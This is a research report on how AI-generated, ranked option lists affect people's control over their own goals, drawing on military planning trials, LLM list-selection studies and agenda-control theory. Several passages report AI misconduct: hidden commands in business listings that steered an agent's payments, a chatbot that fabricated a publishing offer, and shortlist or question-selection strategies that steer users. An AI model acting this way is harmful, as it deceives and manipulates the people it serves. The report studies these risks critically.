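# Human control over goals when AI generates and ranks possible futures

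## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI assistants can propose possible futures for a person and rank them. A nurse who wants to leave hospital work can ask a chatbot for ten careers that would suit her, best first. People can make the same kind of request about holiday plans, pension funds or a city's housing policy. Researchers disagree about how leaving the search and ranking to a machine affects the human role in these decisions. Do people's own goals still govern what happens when they pick from options that a machine has found, filtered and scored?

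Requests like the nurse's are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, draws on a million conversations sampled from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier marked some 38,000 of those, roughly 6%, as requests for advice on what users should do in their own lives. Career and professional questions made up 26% of these requests, or close to 10,000 conversations. The figures cover only Claude's users, and the transcripts don't show what people did afterward, such as whether they took a job.

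### From a goal to a choice

Suppose the nurse wants to leave because she works nights and hardly sees her children. Her goal is then more time with her children, and both a new career and a day-shift post at her present hospital are means to it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) call goals "fundamental objectives" and means "means objectives". They point out that the same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. For example, one student wants knowledge only because it leads to better pay, while another wants it for itself. A request for ten careers names a means but not the goal, so an assistant could answer it perfectly without mentioning the day-shift post.

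Five steps lead from her wish to her decision:

1. She states a goal, well or badly.
2. The system generates futures, meaning possible courses of events that she could choose to pursue. Together they make up the option set.
3. The system gives each future a score, the number by which it ranks them. A score only estimates what a future is worth to her.
4. She sees a shortlist, the part of the option set that reaches her screen. The selector is whoever or whatever decides which futures get onto it, and in what order.
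5. She chooses.

In a chatbot's reply, the middle steps can run together, and the order of the list may be the only sign that the options were scored. Whether or not the steps are separate, the user takes part only at the beginning and the end. The process can also repeat, and what she reads and picks in one round may change the goal she brings to the next (a preference shift, whatever its cause).

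### When a goal is sovereign

Human control requires more than having the final say. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which examines what "meaningful human control" of machines requires, says that people must define the central aims and that their choices must truly shape the outcome. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI produced does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

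In this report, a person's goal is sovereign if it passes tests of control, ownership and revisability. She has control if changing the goal would change the outcome. She owns the goal if she endorses it and did not come to it through manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits her reasoning instead of giving her reasons. The goal is revisable if she can still change it. This is a working definition, not an established term. It leaves open what endorsement requires and where persuasion becomes manipulation, and philosophers disagree about both.

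In the control test, f(g) is the outcome of the five steps when the nurse starts from goal g. She has control if f(g) differs from f(g′) for the other goals g′ that she might seriously have held. The test doesn't require f(g) to be the best possible outcome for g, so how capable the system is doesn't settle whether she has control.

A goal can fail any one of these tests while passing the others. Suppose a staffing agency runs the assistant, and all ten careers on the list lead to night work with the agency's clients. The nurse's wish for time with her children is her own, and she may drop it whenever she likes. She lacks only control, because she would have ended up in the same night work if she had asked for money or adventure.

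In another case, she gets an honest list, but only after several weeks with a chatbot that plays on her fear of falling behind. The chatbot acts on behalf of a company that sells programming courses, and it leads her to want a career in software above everything else. The list accurately reflects her new goal, and she has signed nothing and could change her mind tomorrow, so the goal fails only on ownership.

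To test revisability, suppose she chooses her goal unaided and hands it to an AI agent, a system that acts on her behalf. The agent resigns her post, lets her nursing registration lapse and commits her to five years of training elsewhere. She had control at the start, because a different goal would have led to a different outcome, and the goal was her own. If she regrets the choice by spring, though, she can no longer undo it. *When History Overrides Intent* treats whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over its execution as a separate question. Ordinary commitments such as marriage or a mortgage also limit revision to some extent, and people make them on purpose, so revisability has to be a matter of degree.

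Of the three, ownership is the hardest to check from outside. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for human-like AI, describes a system that disguises pressure as care or expertise, so that the user reaches a decision without noticing any influence. It concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. If so, the nurse's click on "accept" is very weak evidence of ownership.

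### Competence and authenticity

Autonomy is the older and broader idea behind these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it, in its simplest form, as governing oneself, guided by considerations and desires that do not merely come from outside. Philosophers usually divide autonomy into competence and authenticity, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this division to people who use AI to help them decide. Competence is the ability to decide well, which takes memory, imagination, planning, self-control and a sense of when to doubt one's own judgement or the tool's. Authenticity is deciding from one's own values.

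In one of their cases, taken from earlier work by Karlan, a hiring manager has 250 applicants for a junior job, and she uses an AI filter to choose the five or six she will interview. She cares about treating candidates fairly, but filters of this kind are known for worsening human bias. Her values are intact, but she may have acted against them without any sign that she was doing so.

Buijsman and colleagues worry more about slow change in the values themselves. They propose that such a change is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. A lost skill can come back with practice, sometimes as soon as the AI is gone, but a value that has shifted unnoticed is harder to detect and repair because the person now judges partly by it. They don't treat every loss of independence as harmful, however. A programmer who can no longer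 write code alone but writes better code with an AI assistant may have made a good trade.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, adds agency, meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. Authenticity is close to ownership, and without competence a person can make little use of her power to revise. Agency must be added here because the nurse with the staffing agency's list may be both competent and authentic, yet she still ends up working nights because of the system between her and the outcome. The same survey warns that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction and little long-term evidence about it, so any claim that AI has raised or lowered people's autonomy depends on which element researchers measured.

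### Three answers

One answer is that AI-generated options erode people's choice over their goals. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she faces a life-changing, hard-to-reverse decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She *drifts* when she arrives at such a change through small steps and momentum. Ji argues that people facing decisions of this size often don't yet know what they want, and find out slowly by trying things, imitating others and being disappointed. If an AI system gives a person a ranked list before she has found out, with one path presented as the most suitable, she follows that path and appears to others to have chosen it. Having many options on the list would not help, because she has still missed the process that would have made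 the goal her own.

Ji's most striking example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot sent him messages praising the poems, then offering a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, then naming a place to sign it. All of it was fabricated, and he eventually took more than five hundred printed pages of chat to the company's office in Hangzhou. Ji concedes that the case is extreme, and plain falsehood explains much of it. A more ordinary example is a student who picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she would apply for. Ji also grants that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people aspire to, but claims that AI compresses this scattered, revisable influence into one fast, closed path. The argument depends on whether that differs in kind from the influence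 of a pushy parent, and Ji supports it with cases and philosophy, not measurements.

The opposite answer is that machines enlarge choice by showing people futures they would never have thought of. The best evidence for this predates chatbots. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students, who had already chosen a business school, to write down every objective that mattered in that choice. They then showed the students a list of 28 objectives and had them tick the relevant ones. In the first study, with 62 usable responses, students ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which they had not written down. About 71% had overlooked at least one of their own top five. If an unaided person forgets half of what she cares about, her unaided choice is a poor standard of self-rule. Seeing "school nurse" on a list might remind the nurse that she also wants her summers free. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision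 Making with InDecision* (2025) similarly argues that concrete options, real or generated, can help people work out their own criteria, because they "know it when they see it".

Ticking an objective on a list takes little effort, though, and the experiment cannot distinguish an objective that a student already held from one that the list suggested to her. Those who fear erosion and those who hope for enlargement can therefore interpret the same tick in opposite ways. A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), partly addresses this problem. People produced more objectives of their own, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of broad categories, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Some of the enlargement is therefore possible without giving people the objectives themselves.

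The remaining answer is that it depends on who selects and how the person takes part. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* sorts technologies by whether they augment people, configure their choices, simulate their judgement or replace it. The risk to autonomy is greater towards the end of that range. Technologies that filter and score options before a person sees them belong under simulation. The person still decides, but her role becomes "selection rather than origination", and what she learns from experience is how to select.

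*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how people took part in choosing exchange-traded funds to invest in. One tool, RecommendAI, proposed a set of funds with short explanations. The other, ExtendAI, responded to the participant's own written reasoning with feedback on factors and blind spots. People seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with ExtendAI, and tended to blame the AI for bad results with RecommendAI. Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred. Feeling ownership is weaker than meeting the ownership test, but the result suggests that the form of help matters and that users will not reliably choose the form that keeps them most involved.

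Evidence from actual use is mixed, which is consistent with this answer. Using aggregate data that Anthropic provided on roughly 250,000 conversations, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and handed consequential tasks to Claude in over half (Anthropic, 2026). Setting the direction is only the first step, and it is little evidence of who controls the scoring. The technology news site The Decoder reports that a separate Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations found that help with personal questions was empowering in the vast majority of cases but undermined users' judgement in rare ones. The affected users at first rated those conversations favourably, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect the problem.

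### Why speed puts the selector in charge

A human careers adviser who thinks of twelve ideas can talk through all twelve, including the seven she considers bad. This isn't possible when a system generates futures far faster than anyone can read them. If it generates 10,000 futures and shows ten, the nurse has seen 0.1 per cent of the option set. Reading the rest at a minute each would take her more than four working weeks. She can ask for another ten, but the same selector picks those too. Since she cannot inspect the whole option set, she has to trust whoever or whatever chose from it.

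People often trust selectors, and this is sensible when they can tell good work from bad. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI tools give users little help in making that distinction. A radiologist can see when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and knows that the image will be unreliable. A faulty AI recommendation usually comes with no such signal, so the user must rely on general claims about the system's reliability.

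A close look at the shortlist doesn't reveal much either. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two audits in which language models drew up different negotiation agendas for otherwise identical men and women, with more flexibility and caregiving arrangements for the women. Most of the differences were modest, but they held across models and occupations, and each piece of advice was plausible on its own. Although an employer can compare the terms it offers to men and women, a candidate cannot see what her male counterpart was told, so the nurse, who really does want flexible hours, would have no reason to suspect anything.

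A second opinion from another assistant may not help much either. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked top-five advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Options in AI itself appeared in 75% of all lists and 61% of the career lists, and usually ranked first when they appeared. They do not call this bias, because no authoritative list states how often AI should come up. They could, however, check the models' salary estimates against actual pay. The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11% on average and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%. All 11 models leaned the same way on salaries, so a nurse who compared two assistants' figures could find that they agreed and were both too high.

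## How AI systems generate and rank possible futures, and how fast

Before the nurse sees the ten careers on her screen, a system has to turn her request into a target, generate candidates, predict where each one leads, score them and discard most of them. Each step involves decisions about what matters, and usually nobody asks her to make them.

### From a wish to a ranked list

A chatbot starts from a prompt, which is the user's sentence plus whatever else it has stored about her. A request for "ten careers that would suit me" leaves open whether she would move house, how much pay she would give up, and whether she could afford two years of retraining. The model fills these gaps with assumptions that may not appear in its answer.

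Other systems need an explicit objective, a formula to maximise. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents buy restaurant meals and hire contractors for imaginary customers. They measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything on the request and 0 if anything is missing. They set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that usually costs $20, at a restaurant with parking. A full match at $18 gives 40 − 18 = 22. A $10 meal with everything except the parking gives −10, which is worse than buying nothing. This all-or-nothing rule makes the experiment easy to grade, but it is a value judgement, and plenty of people would take the cheap meal and park down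 the street.

The system next needs candidates, which a language model writes one after another and planning software often assembles from parts. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment called MASH, in which the US Air Force tested a chain of three planning tools in May 2026. The first tool recommends actions against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third adds the support that each ranked pair of action and capability needs to become a full plan. If the first tool omits an action, the later tools can't build a plan for it. The day-shift post could be left out of the nurse's list in the same way.

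Each candidate then needs a forecast. Some consequences are easy to put into numbers, such as a starting salary or the chance that a certain missile defeats a certain target, but others are not. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the fog of war, the confusion commanders face in a real fight, is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for one's own side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He thought that simulated personalities of commanders might help. Choosing which consequences to forecast, and how many years ahead, is also a value judgement, because anything missing from the forecast cannot affect the score.

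Scoring possible futures requires deciding how much one good is worth relative to another. Suppose school nursing would give a nurse 15 more hours a week with her children and £3,000 a year less, while medical sales would give her 5 more hours and £9,000 more. If the system values each extra weekly hour at £1,000 a year, sales ranks first, with a score of 14,000 to school nursing's 12,000. At £1,500 an hour, school nursing ranks first, with 19,500 to 16,500. The two jobs tie at £1,200. The nurse has probably never put a price on time with her children, but ranking one job above the other implies a value above or below that figure.

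A chatbot may have no such weights to inspect. A language model does assign probabilities to pieces of text, and researchers can derive scores from these. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models numbered lists and scored each option by the log-probability that the model would answer with that option's number. This score measures how likely the model is to name an option, which is at best an indirect measure of what the option is worth to anyone.

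Finally, the system shortens the list. It might show three options or ten, and it might pick them by score alone or for variety. If it picks ten by score alone, they could all be versions of the same office job.

### How fast the machines are

The Air Force has published unusually concrete figures on machine planning from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software for one task, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The software gave battle managers, the staff who direct such operations, a ranked list to choose from, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

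Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that staff using their usual methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that staff needed about 320 seconds per plan and the tools 0.8, a 400-fold difference in rate. The wait for a set of plans fell by a smaller factor, 120, from 960 seconds to 8. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave DefenseScoop lower figures, with recommendations 16 times faster and 30 times as many solutions. The two officers seem to have counted different things, so the 400-fold figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

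Ohlund also reports that two of the vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read 6,000 of them. During the hour itself, that person could read only 60, or about three of the 300 solutions to each problem, and the ranking determines which three they read.

A minute may also be too short. According to Claude, the errors in the faulty plans were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons despite unsuitable weather. A reader has to know the weapon and check the forecast to catch that error.

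### How good the plans were

Accounts of the quality of the machines' plans in DASH-2 conflict. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The Air Force's own report, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Ohlund also said its error rate was comparable to that of humans, and that a single fix would have raised one vendor's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

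Both accounts could be true, because people writing plans in a hurry make mistakes too. But the number of mistakes somebody has to find is different. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and even at 90%, 600 are not. Staff who write three plans can produce at most three bad ones, and they know how they arrived at them.

AI systems compared much better with human staff in DASH-3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British staff. The task was broader than before and involved planning whole sequences of actions, such as an airstrike or the protection of a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. Staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

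The best of several systems scored 97%, and the published accounts give no scores for the others. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports further caveats from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately took staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written parts into a form its software could use. The simulation mostly left out weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards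 an executable plan. The result is still impressive, and it shows that a well-prepared machine can beat people who are under time pressure and facing an unfamiliar task.

The 2026 experiments have so far added little on quality. In MASH, one captain said that his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one officer's impression, but the speedup is far below 400-fold, probably because he was counting finished tasks, which include the work people do. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis of the data was still going on and gave no viability figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers the most recent DASH but gives no figures for speed or quality.

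In all of these experiments, the goal came from outside the AI systems. The briefing for DASH-3 included the "commander's intent", a military statement of what an operation should achieve, and evaluators looked for plans that fitted it. The figures therefore measure how fast machines search for ways to achieve a given goal. We can't tell from them whether the commander would have changed the goal after seeing 300 ways to achieve it.

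Choosing how to reach a goal still involves values. For example, battle managers weigh the risk to civilians when they pick a weapon, and a tool that ranks weapons for them has to give that risk some weight, even if it is zero. The published accounts don't include the weights.

The exercise also widened the range of options that at least one participant considered, as optimists about AI hope it will. A staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. Having space systems in the exercise made him see that a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Ohlund says that future experiments will pose ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer, which would be closer to the nurse's situation.

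### How reliably models choose from long lists

Someone who reads only three of 300 plans depends on the ranking being good. Lin and colleagues tested this for language models in September 2026, using questions with exactly one right answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 candidates. One task was to find the passage relevant to a question, and another was to pick the diagnosis that fitted a hospital record.

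Accuracy fell as the lists of candidates grew, across tasks and model families. On 1,000 passage questions, increasing the candidates from 5 to 160 lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small model, and from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.3% to 91.2% for the larger Qwen3-30B. Asking the models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers raised some scores but didn't stop the decline.

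These open models are modest, and GPT-5.4, a stronger closed model, did better. On the medical task, it scored 98.5% with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160, and 49.0% with 640. The three open models scored 9% or less with 640. Lin and colleagues tested no other closed model, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap newer systems have closed. The trend from Phi to GPT-5.4 suggests that newer systems would stay accurate with more candidates, but it gives no reason to think that the problem disappears at 6,000.

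Longer prompts alone don't explain the drop. When Lin and colleagues added thousands of words of irrelevant text instead of more candidates, accuracy barely fell and sometimes rose on the passage task, and it fell by less than nine points on the medical task. An option's position did matter. Right answers were spread evenly through the lists, but with 160 candidates on the medical task, the three open models made 46% to 81% of their picks from the first fifth. The pattern held when the researchers numbered the options backwards, so the models were responding to an option's place in the list, not its number. A right answer that came late often failed to displace a wrong one that the model already favoured.

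If a chatbot lists 160 careers for the nurse and then picks the ten best, this bias would favour the ones it listed first. Those are probably the most obvious careers, and she may have thought of them already.

Lin and colleagues also tried two ways of restructuring the comparison. One splits the list into small groups, picks a winner from each and repeats the process with the winners. The other shuffles the whole list several times, has the model choose each time and then has it pick from those choices. Llama-3.1-8B got 57.5% of passage questions right in a single pass with 160 candidates, 71.0% with groups and 76.5% with shuffling, and the gain on the medical task was also roughly 20 points.

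Both methods require more computation, with an average of 42 model calls per question for groups and about six for shuffling. Groups also create a new kind of error, since a good option that loses its first round is eliminated. When Lin and colleagues repeated the shuffling method with five different random seeds, apparently in the same setting, they got 54.4%, which is below the single pass. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The evidence for the gain from groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for the larger gain from shuffling.

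### When agents search and buy

Models are given their options in a multiple-choice test, but agents in the market that Bansal and colleagues built had to search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. An error at one step could lead to errors at the next. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers.

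With ordinary search, longer lists of results made customers worse off. Going from 3 results to 100 cut their total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, a term for people sometimes making worse choices when they have more options, though the cause may be different here. Most of the agents contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and got no better results.

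Part of the explanation may be that every model strongly preferred the first offer to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, while third offers were almost never chosen in most tests. An agent with 100 results is more likely to start talking to a poor match, receive a poor offer early and take it. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models, which chose almost evenly among three identical businesses. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its menu, and the customer never learns about the second offer.

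Newer models were better only in some ways. Bansal and colleagues also let businesses include fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to the AI in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while the hidden commands often made the older GPT-4o send all its payments to the cheating business. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that took the first offer every time in some tests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Buyers might remove much of the bias by instructing the AI to wait for several offers, but the experiment didn't test this.

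### Suggestions and irrelevant options

The order of options is one of several things that can change a model's choice without changing the merits of any option. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) compared models with people in a game where players pay to uncover the contents of baskets of prizes and then choose one. In some rounds the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest holding for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models between 62% and 99%. When the game marked one basket as the default, people chose it in 88% of rounds, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it in nearly all.

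Following the default was sensible in this game, because it was usually a good basket and raised everyone's earnings. The random suggestion is more worrying, and every model earned less than people did in that case. But two models were less willing than people to accept a suggestion made after they had chosen. The tests covered models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The study is better evidence that a machine reading options on someone's behalf can be easier to steer than that person.

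Even an option that nobody would choose can affect the scores of the others. Suppose a system rates school nursing as twice as likely to suit the nurse as medical sales. Adding "lighthouse keeper" to the list should not change that ratio. Choice theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people often violate it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested it on Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The main task was to sort customer requests into categories.

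In close cases, adding one option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. This was more than the variation between identical runs, and it happened even when the added option got at most 0.1% of the probability. On one set of banking requests, the top choice changed in 5–6% of all cases when the added option was unrelated or similar, and in 15% when it was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Average accuracy hardly changed, so the switches helped about as often as they hurt. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical factor grew to almost 3 and accuracy fell by about four points.

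This complicates the control test. The outcome f(g) is supposed to depend on the nurse's goal, but with a ranker like this it also depends on the other options on the list. She could state the same goal twice and get a different first choice. Rajput and colleagues found that they could remove the effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, because it could no longer compare the options with one another.

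## How the choice of what to show can decide the outcome

A ranker that favours early options makes mistakes that benefit nobody in particular. But a selector with its own interests can deliberately steer the nurse by choosing which options she sees, even if everything it tells her is true and she makes the final choice.

### The shortlist model

Suppose the option set O holds five futures, and u(x) is what future x is worth to the nurse. She sees only the shortlist S and picks the best item on it. Her loss is the gap between the best future in the whole set and the best one she saw:

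loss = (highest u in O) − (highest u in S)

The selector attaches its own values to the same futures.

| Future | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the nurse | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to the selector | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

If she saw all five options, she would choose A. The selector shows her only C, D and E, and she freely picks C, the option the selector ranks highest. C is worth 6 to her and A is worth 10, so she loses 4. Nobody has lied to her or pressured her, and C is the best of the three options she was shown.

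The control test gives a mixed result here. The nurse's goal still makes some difference, because she would end up with D if her goal changed so that D suited her best. But no goal she could hold would get her A or B.

A selector can get a person to choose a particular future by leaving out every future she likes better and filling the rest of the shortlist with ones she likes less. With a shortlist of ten and 10,000 options, this works for 9,991 of them, all but the nine she likes least, because the selector needs nine worse futures to fill the list. The selector also needs a fair idea of her values. This limits a stranger in a shop more than an assistant that has months of her messages.

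Narrowing the options can also help the nurse. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses the same arrangement, in which an algorithm picks k of n items and a person picks one of the k. The algorithm may narrow the set because a person couldn't review all n, or because it has information about the items that the person lacks. If the selector shared the nurse's values and estimated them well, every list would include A and she would lose nothing.

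### Steering a group by its agenda

Controlling what comes up for a decision can influence a group even more. Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried this on their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, so they arranged the questions to favour the fleet they wanted, and the club voted for it. After further tests on laboratory committees, they concluded that in some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they didn't yet know how wide that range was.

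The order of questions can change what a group chooses. In an invented example, a club of 100 members is deciding which planes to buy. Forty members want only small planes, 35 want a mixed fleet and 25 want only large planes. The 40 and the 25 all rank the mixed fleet second, and the 35 prefer small planes to large ones. If the chair first asks whether to buy one type or a mixture, one type wins by 65 to 35, and small planes then beat large ones. If the chair first asks whether to buy any large planes, yes wins by 60 to 40, and the mixed fleet then beats the all-large one by 75 to 25. Asking about types first therefore gives the club an all-small fleet, although 60 members prefer the mixed one.

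These members vote for whichever side contains their favourite and don't look ahead. Earlier theory suggested that voters who do look ahead are much harder to steer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that this protection often fails if the agenda setter can choose each proposal in the light of the votes so far. In their main example, there are four policies and a default, which stays in place unless a majority votes for the setter's proposal. One set of voters that fits it looks like this:

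| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, and there are three rounds. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and the voters pass each one. They end up with w, although all three prefer z.

Voters 1 and 3 foresee the outcome when they accept y in the first round. Rejecting y would lead to x after the two remaining rounds, while accepting it leads to w, which they both prefer to x. Both would rather keep z, but they can't, because if z survived to the last round, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it.

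Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. The general theorem assumes that the number of policies is finite, that nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and that the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. Under these assumptions, the setter gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. She doesn't have to commit to a plan in advance.

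Manipulability is common where policies vary in many ways. In the standard model that treats policies as positions in a space, it almost always holds with three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. It may or may not hold with a short list of fixed options.

The setter's power also depends on the process ending. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which voters can reopen the question forever, and the setter has much less power in those models. A setter without a natural deadline therefore benefits from creating one.

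### From a group to one person

The voters' cycle can't occur with one person whose preferences are consistent. A selector that makes the nurse one proposal after another can only move her to futures she prefers to the one she already has. If her fallback is E, worth 2, the selector proposes C and she accepts. If her fallback is B, worth 8, she would accept only A, which the selector ranks even lower than B, so it proposes nothing and she keeps B. A good fallback therefore protects her, though it didn't protect the voters, who started with z and lost it.

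The selector still decides which futures she sees among those she would prefer to her fallback. The worse her fallback is, the more of these futures it can choose from.

But people aren't always consistent, and when they aren't, the theorem can apply to a single person. Suppose the nurse cares about pay, hours and interest, and given any two jobs, prefers the one that is better on at least two of these criteria. If the rankings of four jobs by pay, hours and interest match the three voters' rankings of w, x, y and z, her preferences form a cycle. An assistant could then lead her from job z to job w, which is worse on all three criteria, through a series of steps she approves. She could avoid this by waiting a day and starting again from z, unless the offer expires first.

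Even a consistent person can lose out if she doesn't know what depends on her answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a synthetic test that changes only the policy for asking the shopper questions. The program that makes the final recommendation has no information about sponsorship. An assistant can ask about an attribute on which the sponsored product excels and never mention another that the shopper cares about more. Even if she answers truthfully and the recommender follows her answers faithfully, she may get an inferior product. The test involved no real consumers, so it demonstrates a possible route of influence but doesn't show how common it is. Similarly, an assistant that asked the nurse about pay but never about hours could honestly recommend medical sales based on her answers.

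### Options that nobody picks

In the shortlist model, one more option can't hurt the nurse, because she ignores it if it is worse than what she has. Choice theorists make a similar assumption, called regularity, about choices that involve chance. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* gives it as

P(i|C′) ≤ P(i|C)

where C′ is the set C with something added and i is an option in C. Adding an option should never make a person more likely to choose one that was already there. It is a weaker demand than the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but people violate regularity too.

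Adding a decoy to a pair of options can change which of the two people choose. A decoy is clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed British adults photographs of olive oil bottles, with bigger bottles costing more. When the choice was between a full big bottle and a full small one, 42.5% chose the big one. When other participants also saw a partly full big bottle at the same price as the full one, 69.9% chose the full big bottle. Adding a partly full small bottle instead raised the share choosing the full small one from 57.5% to 80.1%.

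Only 24 people picked a decoy, and Brendl and colleagues left them out of these percentages. Even if all 24 had been in the group with the big decoy, about two-thirds of that group would still have chosen the full big bottle. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which the shift was smaller. When people could choose between six dollars and a nice pen, 36% took the pen. When a plain pen was added, 46% took the nice pen and 2% took the plain one.

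Decoys don't work everywhere. When Brendl and colleagues used differences that people can't see as more or less of something, such as colour, the decoy instead drove people away from the option it resembled. Outside the laboratory, the effect can be tiny. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They compared pairs of popular wines in shops where the other wines on sale made one or the other look good. Preferences moved by roughly 1%, far less than 27 points, though the researchers had to infer what was on the shelf from what other customers bought that day, which probably blurs the result.

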